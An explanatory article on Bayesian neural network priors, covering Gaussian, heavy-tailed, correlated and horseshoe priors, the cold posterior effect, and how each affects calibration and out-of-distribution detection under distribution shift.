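# Heavy-tailed, noise-contrastive and input-dependent priors for neural networks, and their use for uncertainty under distribution shift

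## What a prior does in a neural network, and why shifted data exposes it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the examples well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and predicts by averaging over many settings. Researchers hope that settings that agree on familiar inputs will disagree on unfamiliar ones, so that the disagreement can serve as a warning.

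Conventional networks lack such a warning. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) points out that a classifier's output scores look like probabilities but are uncalibrated, and that they often stay high when the network is wrong about an input unlike its training data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) recounts a theorem that a network built from rectified linear units, a very common design, grows arbitrarily confident as a training input is multiplied by ever larger numbers.

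A Bayesian neural network (BNN) starts from a prior, which is a distribution over its weights before it has seen any labels. The default is the isotropic Gaussian, which makes every weight an independent normal variable with mean zero and the same variance. People chose it mostly for convenience, and it encodes very little about how a network should behave on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have looked for alternatives.

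### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The prior is $p(w)$. The likelihood $p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels that actually occurred. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the same for every $w$ and only makes the total come to one. For a new input $x^*$, the prediction is an average over the posterior:

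$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this averaging is the distinguishing feature of the Bayesian approach. In their account, ordinary training replaces the posterior with a spike at its highest point. This does little harm if the data single out one setting of the weights. But modern networks usually have so many weights that very different settings fit the same data, and the spike ignores all but one of them.

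Two kinds of uncertainty end up in the prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data cannot remove it; D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the example of a photograph too blurred to identify the object. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function is right, and more data can shrink it. For a numerical outcome the two simply add:

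$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x^*, w])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

### One weight and ten data points

The prior's role is easiest to see in a model with a single weight, $y = wx + \text{noise}$, which is a straight line through the origin plus noise. The noise has variance 1, the prior is $w \sim N(0,1)$, and there are ten training points, all at $x = 1$.

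Precisions (one over the variance) add up in this model. The prior contributes 1 and each data point contributes $x^2 = 1$, so the posterior precision is 11 and the posterior variance of $w$ is 1/11. The prediction at $x$ is $wx$, which makes its epistemic variance $x^2/11$. That is 0.09 at $x = 1$ and 2.27 at $x = 5$. The noise adds 1 in both places. Near the data, then, almost all the uncertainty is noise, and at $x = 5$ most of it is ignorance. (The general formula for Bayesian linear regression, which Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, apply to the last layer of a network, gives the same numbers.)

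Now suppose the ten labels average 2, and compare this prior with a much vaguer one.

| Prior on $w$ | Mean prediction at $x=1$ | Epistemic variance at $x=1$ | Mean prediction at $x=5$ | Epistemic variance at $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$ | 1.82 | 0.09 | 9.09 | 2.27 |
| $N(0,100)$ | 2.00 | 0.10 | 9.99 | 2.50 |

At $x = 1$ the two priors lead to predictions 0.18 apart, which is small next to noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it would take many test points there to tell the priors apart. At $x = 5$ the gap is 0.90. The prior affects the predictions at both points, but near the training data the labels mostly outweigh it, so its effect is easier to see on shifted data.

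If the model sees 1,000 points at $x = 1$ instead of ten, the epistemic variance at $x = 5$ falls to 0.025, so the model is nearly certain about a region where it has no data. That certainty is justified if the true function is a straight line through the origin, but badly misplaced if the function bends after $x = 2$. The model assumed a straight line before seeing any data, and no number of points at $x = 1$ can test that assumption. D'Angelo and Henning show the same problem in a model with only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the data. Bayes' rule alone therefore does not make a model cautious on unfamiliar inputs; the prior must also include functions that fit the data but disagree on those inputs.

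### Why this becomes obscure in a deep network

The prior in the one-weight model is easy to interpret. It means that the slope is probably between −2 and 2. The prior on a single weight deep inside a network can't be interpreted this way. Wilson and Izmailov write that "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning". The prior over functions matters instead, which is the distribution of functions produced by drawing all the weights at random from the weight prior. The weight prior and the architecture together imply this function prior, but nobody specified it explicitly.

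A simple prior on a network's weights can imply an odd prior on the functions the network computes. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew weights from $N(0,1)$ for networks of two, four and eight layers and plotted the resulting functions, which flattened into horizontal lines as depth grew. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) did the same with ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each draw produced a network that gave high probability to the same few classes for every picture. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform, so looking only at the average would have made this prior seem neutral.

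A standard Gaussian prior is more informative than it seems. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, notes that in high dimensions it concentrates the probability on a thin spherical shell. With a million independent $N(0,1)$ weights, the length of the weight vector is almost always within two or three units of 1,000. This is a strong assumption about the weights that rarely reflects what anyone believes.

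Wilson and Izmailov are less worried, because they think the architecture largely determines which functions the prior favours. When they drew a small image network's weights from Gaussian priors, its outputs before training were more correlated for two handwritten digits of the same class than for two of different classes. They also cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a wide range of prior variances worked well on photographs and film reviews.

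This is decent evidence that Gaussian priors are harmless on familiar data, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar data. The one-weight model is also insensitive to its prior at $x = 1$.

More data does not always remove the prior's influence. Wenzel and colleagues observe that the log posterior contains $n$ terms from the data and only one from the prior, so the prior's influence fades as $1/n$. But this holds for a network of fixed size, and the training data never constrain some weights at all. Fisher and Marzouk let the network, the input dimension and the training set grow together, with a prior on weight settings that they had built to fit the data equally well, and the predictive variance did not shrink. They studied a two-layer network with an artificial prior, and they leave open whether large BNNs in general ever "forget" their priors.

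A network's function prior can be inspected directly in the special case where its layers become infinitely wide. The prior then becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together.

### Three tasks that often get confused

"Robust under distribution shift" can mean at least three things, two of which *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) separates with a driving example. If a system trained on sunny roads encounters snow, it should still recognise cars even though the inputs look different. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. If a deer steps into the road and the system has no class for deer, it should flag the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) and decline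 to classify it.

In the remaining task, domain generalization, the training data come from several known domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the network must predict well on an unseen one, such as sketches. The aim resembles accuracy under covariate shift, but here a method can learn from the training set how domains vary.

The line between shifts a model should withstand and shifts it should flag is partly a matter of choice. If enough snow covers the lens, no classification makes sense, even though the set of labels has not changed. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) acknowledges that this line is not universally defined. One definition in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes this choice by counting as OOD whatever the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to.

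Improving at one of these tasks can make a network worse at the other. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a network trained with outlier exposure, which trains it to be unsure about images from outside its task, became better at flagging most sets of images from unknown classes but worse at classifying shifted images from known classes. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading detection methods lost much of their performance once the test included altered images of known classes, which they should have accepted. D'Angelo and Henning suspect a general trade-off. Prior knowledge helps a network generalize by ruling out functions, usually over the whole input space, and those functions can then no longer disagree with the remaining ones far from the data.

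Izmailov and colleagues trained a near-exact BNN on CIFAR-10. It was slightly better than an ensemble of ordinary networks at recognising when an image was foreign, but it was the worst method they tried on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Doing well on one of these tasks therefore doesn't show that a method will do well on the other.

### How to score a prediction

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it ignores confidence. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes confidence into account:

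$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D)$$

where the sum runs over $N$ test points. Giving the true label a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the score.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Lower is better, but the number means little without accuracy, because a model that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated on familiar data. The counterpart for regression is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a model's stated 95% intervals. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering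 regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found across seven datasets that coverage held on familiar data, declined under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift.

OOD detection needs a different score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). To compute it, one ranks a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs by the model's uncertainty, often the entropy of its class probabilities. AUROC is the chance that a random foreign input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, so a model whose probabilities are far off can still score well.

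### How to compute the posterior, roughly

The integral over a neural network's posterior has no closed form, so every experiment tests a prior together with some approximation. Either could cause a bad result.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method. It treats $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$ as a landscape, gives the current weights a random push, and lets them roll. It then accepts or rejects the point they reach, which corrects for numerical error. If run for long enough, HMC yields samples from the true posterior. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

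Stochastic-gradient sampling is the affordable relative. It estimates the slope of $U$ from a small batch of data and adds noise at each step. The simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \hat U(w) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I)$$

with step size $\eta$. It normally skips the accept-or-reject step, which introduces a bias. How serious a bias is in dispute. Wenzel and colleagues found close agreement with HMC on very small networks, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found clearly different predictions on realistic ones.

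Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, typically an independent normal for each weight, and finds the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior, $\int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\,dw$. This is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))$$

in which the prior appears as an explicit penalty. With the KL in this order, $q$ pays heavily for putting mass where the posterior has almost none, so it tends to settle in one region and miss the others. In a one-dimensional test by Wilson and Izmailov it was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

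The MAP solution is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$, we find it by minimising $-\log p(D \mid w) + \|w\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, which is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The prior still affects the solution, but a single weight setting does not represent epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random start. Five to ten copies are typical, according to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann et al., 2023). The method was introduced as an alternative to BNNs, but Wilson and Izmailov argue that it approximates the Bayesian average well because separate runs reach different regions of the posterior.

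A new prior has to beat two baselines, MAP and deep ensembles, and ensembles are hard to beat. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to label sleep stages in recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on similar mice and on five cohorts that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. For one of their two architectures, going from MAP to a ten-member ensemble cut the NLL from 0.186 to 0.142 on familiar recordings and from 0.481 to 0.299 on shifted ones. The other architecture gained less under shift. These gains did not come from the prior, because every method within an architecture used the same Gaussian. Sørensen and colleagues chose its variance by performance on recordings from the familiar cohort, which is common practice even though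 the prior's effect is least visible on such data.

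## Laplace and Student-t priors tested on image classifiers

Tuning the variance of a Gaussian prior leaves its shape unchanged. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) tested other shapes by comparing the isotropic Gaussian with two heavy-tailed priors, the Laplace and the Student-t, and with a Gaussian that correlates neighbouring weights in an image filter. Most of their evidence comes from data similar to the training data, but they also measured calibration on rotated digits and how well the networks detected images unlike those they were trained on.

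### Three priors with the same variance

The Laplace density with scale $b$ has variance $2b^2$ and is

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|w|}{b}\right)$$

The Student-t density with $\nu$ degrees of freedom is

$$p(w) \propto \Big(1 + w^2/\nu\Big)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the constant left out here only makes the density integrate to one. The variance is $\nu/(\nu-2)$ when $\nu$ is above 2, and the density approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. Fortuin and colleagues used $\nu = 3$, which gives quite heavy tails but a finite variance.

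Comparing tails makes sense only at equal variance. At variance 1, the Laplace has scale $b = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and the rescaled Student-t has density $2/\big(\pi(1+w^2)^2\big)$.

| Prior with variance 1 | Chance of size below 0.1 | Chance of size above 4 | Chance of size above 10 | Pull towards zero at 4 | Pull towards zero at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.00006 | about $10^{-23}$ | 4 | 8 |
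| Laplace | 0.13 | 0.0035 | 0.0000007 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Student-t, $\nu = 3$ | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A layer of 10,000 independent weights would have, on average, about 35 beyond ±4 under the Laplace prior, about 62 under the Student-t and fewer than one under the Gaussian. The heavy-tailed priors also put more probability very close to zero, so they favour layers with many tiny weights and a few large ones.

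The "pull" in the table is the slope of $-\log p(w)$, the force that the prior adds during training or sampling. It grows with the weight under a Gaussian, stays constant under a Laplace, and fades under a Student-t once the weight is large. The Student-t therefore does little to shrink a large weight that the data favour.

The Student-t also has a useful second description. Give each weight its own random variance, and draw the weight from a Gaussian with that variance:

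$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}, \tfrac{\nu}{2}\right), \qquad w \mid \sigma^2 \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging over $\sigma^2$ gives exactly the Student-t density. Most weights have a modest variance and stay small, while a few have a very large one.

### What ordinary training produces

Fortuin and colleagues chose these candidates by examining networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm. They used a uniform prior during training to avoid imposing assumptions about the weights. They trained two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer, and had three layers with 100 hidden units each. The other was a small convolutional network, which slides 3×3 filters across the image. They also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

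The weights of the fully connected network and the small convolutional network had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace fitted those of the fully connected network reasonably well. In the ResNet-20, fitted values of $\nu$ were small in the early layers and much larger in the later ones, where the weights were close to Gaussian. The proposed explanation is that an early filter responds to a small part of its input, so it needs a few large weights and many near zero.

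The convolutional filters also had spatial structure. Neighbouring weights within a filter tended to have similar values, while distant ones were uncorrelated or had opposite signs. In the ResNet-20 these correlations appeared in every layer and strengthened with depth. This suggested a Gaussian prior in which weights from different filters stay independent, but two weights at positions $j$ and $j'$ of the same filter have covariance

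$$\mathrm{cov}(w_j, w_{j'}) = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d(j,j')}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance in pixels and $\sigma = \lambda = 1$. Direct neighbours then have a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners of a 3×3 filter one of 0.06.

The correlated prior favours filters that respond to smooth patches and largely ignore alternation between neighbouring pixels, which is sensible for photographs. When a random filter acts on a patch in which all nine pixels equal 1, the variance of its output is 9 with independent weights and about 25 with correlated ones. On a checkerboard of +1 and −1, correlation lowers the variance from 9 to about 4. The prior can't reproduce the negative correlations in the trained filters, though, because its formula gives only positive ones.

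### Are trained weights a good guide to a prior?

Fortuin and colleagues justify their procedure as a rough, manual version of expectation maximisation, which alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and refitting the prior to those weights. They concede that their procedure risks overfitting, but argue that BNNs usually underfit and that they took only the family of distributions from the trained weights, not its exact parameters.

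There is a good theoretical reason to look at fitted weights, but it requires many tasks. If one draws many datasets from the model itself and takes one posterior sample for each, the samples follow the prior exactly:

$$\int p(w \mid D)\,p(D)\,dD = p(w)$$

A histogram of the weights in one MNIST network pools many weights from a single task, so it can't distinguish independent heavy-tailed weights from groups of Gaussian weights on different scales. If every weight had a Gaussian prior but the variance differed between groups, the pooled histogram would still have heavy tails, for the same reason that random variances turn a Gaussian into a Student-t. SGD may also be partly responsible for the shape, since Fortuin and colleagues cite work in which it produced heavy-tailed weights by itself.

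Their own results contain a more direct warning. The small convolutional network had heavy-tailed weights too, yet heavy-tailed priors did not help it.

In *Priors Matter*, a later study with more tasks, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) examined deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the long-run reward of each action. They pooled the hidden-layer weights of agents trained in 18 environments and again found that a Laplace fitted much better than a Gaussian. They then gave a Bayesian agent a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation as the tuned Gaussian, changing nothing else. The agent earned higher rewards on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. A flexible prior fitted to trained weights did better still, even though the fitting excluded the MinAtar games.

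Trained weights can therefore suggest a prior that carries over to related tasks. But they only reflect the fit to the training data, and two priors can match them equally well while implying different functions away from that data. The link between weight tails and functions is also indirect. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that a network with purely Gaussian weights has heavier-tailed outputs as its depth grows.

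### The sampling experiment

To test the priors, Fortuin and colleagues used a stochastic-gradient sampler on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each chain ran for 2,700 epochs, or passes through the training data, in 60 cycles of 45. They discarded the first 50 of each chain's 300 samples. They ran five chains for every combination of network, dataset, prior and temperature (explained below). The main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

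In fully connected networks, both heavy-tailed priors lowered test error and NLL on MNIST and FashionMNIST, except for the Student-t on MNIST at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues call the gain at the ordinary Bayesian setting "considerable", though they show the image results only as graphs. They found much the same ranking of priors when they multiplied or divided the prior variance by four, used two or four layers, or changed the activation function.

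Heavy-tailed priors clearly improved predictions on in-distribution images but gave no consistent benefit on shifted or out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. For the digit networks, they worsened calibration on rotated digits, a covariate shift, and left OOD detection on FashionMNIST images about the same. For the FashionMNIST networks, they improved calibration but worsened OOD detection.

In the small convolutional networks, the isotropic and correlated Gaussian priors beat the heavy-tailed priors on almost every measure, apart from calibration on FashionMNIST, though the differences were small at the ordinary Bayesian setting. The correlated prior was only slightly better than the isotropic one in these networks. It improved more in the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at low temperatures, where it was also considerably better than the other priors at calibration and OOD detection. This is the paper's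 most encouraging result for unfamiliar data, but it relies on low temperatures, which depart from the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

The appendices report how well the sampler worked using $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. It should be at most about 1.01, and larger values mean that the chains have not converged to the same distribution. Measured on the test loss, $\hat R$ was between 1.000 and 1.009 for all the fully connected and small convolutional networks. For the ResNet-20 it was 1.109 to 1.125 without data augmentation and 1.047 to 1.066 with it. The small-network comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the ResNet ones.

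The appendices also cover nine standard regression datasets, again with fully connected networks. The Student-t had the lowest median squared error on four of them, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. The Student-t scored 0.96 on kin8nm and 1.68 on naval, compared with 1.52 and 1.15 for the Gaussian. But $\hat R$ ranged from about 1.5 to 2.5, so the chains were far from converging, and we can't tell from these results which prior is better. At most they suggest that the advantage of heavy tails in fully connected classifiers does not extend to fully connected networks in general.

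Almost all the BNNs beat a single SGD-trained network on NLL, calibration and OOD detection, although that network was often competitive on error. The experiments did not include a deep ensemble baseline, so they show that one BNN prior can be better than another, but not that a BNN with the better prior is the best use of the computation.

### The cold posterior effect

Fortuin and colleagues had a second reason to look for new priors. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues had found that a BNN often predicts better if one artificially sharpens its posterior. They raised it to a power:

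$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

$T$ is the temperature. $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, $T < 1$ gives a "cold" one, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability concentrates where the posterior density is highest. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, temperatures far below 1 gave clearly better predictions than $T = 1$, a result called the cold posterior effect.

The result is awkward for Bayesians because $T = 1$ should give the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler works. Setting $T = 0.1$ is like counting every label ten times and making the prior ten times as strong.

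Cooling also reduces uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. In the one-weight model, setting $T = 0.1$ cuts the epistemic variance at $x = 5$ from 2.27 to 0.23 without changing the mean prediction. Tuning the temperature on familiar data can therefore remove the uncertainty meant to flag unfamiliar inputs.

Fortuin and colleagues found that OOD detection got worse as the temperature fell in fully connected networks with Gaussian priors, as the simple model would suggest, but got better in the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

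In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect, which supports the view that the Gaussian prior had caused it. The convolutional results are harder to interpret because the heavy-tailed priors removed the effect without improving predictions at $T = 1$, where all the priors performed about equally. As the temperature fell, predictions improved under the Gaussian priors and deteriorated under the heavy-tailed ones. In the ResNet-20, the correlated prior improved predictions but increased the cold posterior effect, so a small effect is not a reliable sign of a good prior.

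### Wrong prior, wrong likelihood or data augmentation?

One simple explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues, using a near-exact sampler, concluded that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. Fortuin and colleagues also found that it almost vanished on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) describes a likely mechanism. The usual way of adding augmentation to a BNN undercounts the training data, which softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit, and cooling counteracts this by sharpening the likelihood.

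But augmentation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro and colleagues worked out how augmentation should enter the likelihood, and the effect persisted in their corrected model. A network for film reviews in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior* showed the effect without any augmentation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) reports that augmentation made the effect slightly smaller on astronomical images.

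Another explanation is that the likelihood is wrong because benchmark labels are unusually clean. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison supposes that $S$ people label each image independently and that the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that they agree on label $y$ is $p(y \mid x, w)^S$. This is the original likelihood cooled to $T = 1/S$, so in this account a cold likelihood is correct for curated data.

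*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) makes the related argument that common BNN priors overestimate the randomness in the labels of datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. We would expect to learn almost nothing if someone relabelled a CIFAR-10 picture, and a cold posterior can reflect that belief better than the ordinary posterior.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested these explanations separately. They first trained without augmentation on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Neither dataset showed a cold posterior effect, although people had curated both. They then simulated curation by using a trained network as a panel of labellers and keeping only the images on which the whole panel agreed. The effect appeared only when they curated the test set as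 well as the training set, probably because confident predictions score better on a test set without ambiguous images.

To test the prior, they gave it more influence by training on random subsets of SVHN, with between 4,096 and 32,768 images, for the same number of steps. The effect appeared and was stronger for smaller subsets. Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature at every size, because random subsampling does not change how people curated the images.

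In a toy problem, Noci and colleagues drew two clusters of points for which the best possible boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, the ordinary posterior gave a more complicated boundary than the cold one, which suggested that the Gaussian prior might give too much weight to complicated functions.

Noci and colleagues conclude that the effect has several causes and that no simple fix is likely. The subsampling result is the best evidence against the Gaussian prior, because nothing else in the set-up should have changed. But they could not rule out errors in the sampler, and they did not test whether a heavy-tailed prior would remove the effect.

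A poor fit to the training data may be the common element. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect indicates underfitting. It also gives a regression example in which a wrong likelihood causes overfitting, so a "warm" posterior with $T > 1$ predicts better. Saying that the model is wrong is therefore too vague an explanation, since a wrong model can require either a cold or a warm posterior.

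If underfitting is the problem, a prior that favours confident predictions might replace cooling. Marek and colleagues found that changing the scale of a Gaussian weight prior does not achieve this. With a large scale, random draws from the prior were very confident about CIFAR-10 images, yet at $T = 1$ the posterior had low confidence whatever the scale. They then put a prior directly on the predicted class probabilities $\hat y_k$ for the training images, starting from the Dirichlet form

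$$\log p(\hat y) = \sum_k (\alpha - 1)\log \hat y_k + \text{const}$$

With $\alpha < 1$, this prior favours confident predictions. Its density grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, which leaves no valid posterior over the weights, so Marek and colleagues capped it. The capped prior nearly matched a cold posterior. It addresses performance on familiar data, since it rewards confidence at the training inputs and does not specify what the predictions should be elsewhere.

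The Q-learning experiments by van der Vaart and colleagues fit the view that the cold posterior effect has several causes at once. Their agents performed better at low temperatures even without augmentation. A prior fitted to trained weights nearly closed the gap between temperatures in three games, but agents at $T = 0$ performed about as well as before. When they also fitted the likelihood to the observed errors, $T = 1$ beat $T = 0$ in every game except one, in which the agent learned nothing. But all the agents with the fitted likelihood did much worse than those with only the fitted prior, so the cold posterior effect again disappeared while performance fell.

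### When the approximation is at fault

Adlam and colleagues showed that the cold posterior effect can arise without poor inference, in Gaussian process regression, where the exact posterior is available. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that poor inference can also be enough to cause it. They obtained the effect in linear regression with the correct prior, the correct likelihood and no augmentation. The cause was mean-field variational inference, the common form of variational inference that treats all weights as independent in the approximate posterior.

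Extending the one-weight model to two weights shows how this happens. Let $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \text{noise}$, with an $N(0,1)$ prior on each weight, noise variance 1 and ten data points, all at $(1, 1)$. The data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ quite well but give no information about the difference $w_1 - w_2$. The weights therefore have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior. The mean-field approximation has no correlations and gives each weight a variance of 1/11.

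| Test input | Exact epistemic variance | Mean-field epistemic variance | Temperature that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, as in training | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| $(1, -1)$, unfamiliar | 2.0 | 0.18 | 11 |

The mean-field approximation is underconfident on familiar inputs and badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Lowering the temperature corrects the underconfidence but worsens the overconfidence. Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with an isotropic Gaussian prior, the mean-field variance is on average at least as large as the exact variance on the training inputs. On real regression datasets, they found that temperatures below 1 brought the approximation closest to the exact predictions on familiar data, while unfamiliar data always needed a higher temperature, often above 1.

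Many variational methods cool only the likelihood, which is equivalent to shrinking the KL penalty. Without cooling, this penalty outweighs the data in very wide networks, and the predictions revert to the prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied whether cooling can prevent this. They analysed linear networks with one hidden layer of width $M$ and let the temperature fall as $T = \tau/M^c$. The mean prediction starts to respond to the data at $c = 1/2$, but the variance stays at its prior value until $c = 1$, by which point the mean is the plain least-squares fit, with no influence from the prior. The right $\tau$ can recover either the correct mean or the correct variance, but no schedule of this form recovers both.

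Variational inference takes much less compute than sampling, but using it to compare priors can make the choice of prior seem unimportant. When Fortuin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison with mean-field variational inference, the results were far worse than with sampling on every measure except calibration, and all the priors performed about the same.

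## Later heavy-tailed priors: horseshoe, Dirichlet scale mixture and hierarchical Student-t

The Laplace and Student-t priors that Fortuin and colleagues tested have heavy tails, but they give every weight the same scale, which the user must choose. Several later priors treat the scales as unknown, so the data can shrink some weights much more than others. These priors work best on small datasets, and most of the evidence for them comes from inputs similar to the training data. One of them, HABNN, was also tested on shifted inputs, but the main measure in those tests is badly flawed.

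### The horseshoe

The horseshoe prior comes from regression problems with many inputs, most of them irrelevant. It gives each weight a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is the product of two random scales:

$$w_k \mid \tau, \lambda_k \sim N(0, \tau^2\lambda_k^2), \qquad \lambda_k \sim C^+(0,1), \qquad \tau \sim C^+(0,\tau_0)$$

$C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a Student-t with one degree of freedom. All the weights share the global scale $\tau$, which becomes small if, judging by the data, few weights matter. Each weight also has its own local scale $\lambda_k$, with a median of 1. This scale exceeds 10 about 6% of the time and 100 about 0.6% of the time, so a few weights can stay large even when $\tau$ is tiny.

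The effect is easiest to see in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, which Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use as their starting point. Let $\hat w_k$ be the least-squares estimate of a weight, the value that fits the data best without any prior. Given the scales, the posterior mean is

$$\bar w_k = (1-\kappa_k)\,\hat w_k, \qquad \kappa_k = \frac{1}{1+z^2\lambda_k^2}$$

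where $z$ grows with the global scale and the amount of data. A $\kappa_k$ near 1 means that the prior shrinks the weight almost to zero, and a $\kappa_k$ near 0 means that it leaves the weight alone. At $z = 1$ the density of $\kappa_k$ is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1, and the prior takes its name from this shape.

A small global scale makes the differences between priors clear. With $z = 0.1$:

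| Prior | Chance that a weight loses over 90% of its value | Chance that it keeps over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 |
| Student-t, $\nu = 3$ | 0.97 | 0.00005 |
| Horseshoe | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The Gaussian prior shrinks every weight by 99%. In a layer of 10,000 weights, the horseshoe would leave about 200 nearly untouched, while the Student-t would leave fewer than one on average. The horseshoe can therefore use a much smaller global scale and still keep the important weights.

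The prior barely constrains the weights that escape shrinkage. Their scales can become very large, which makes sampling slow and numerically unstable.

### A variance budget for each node

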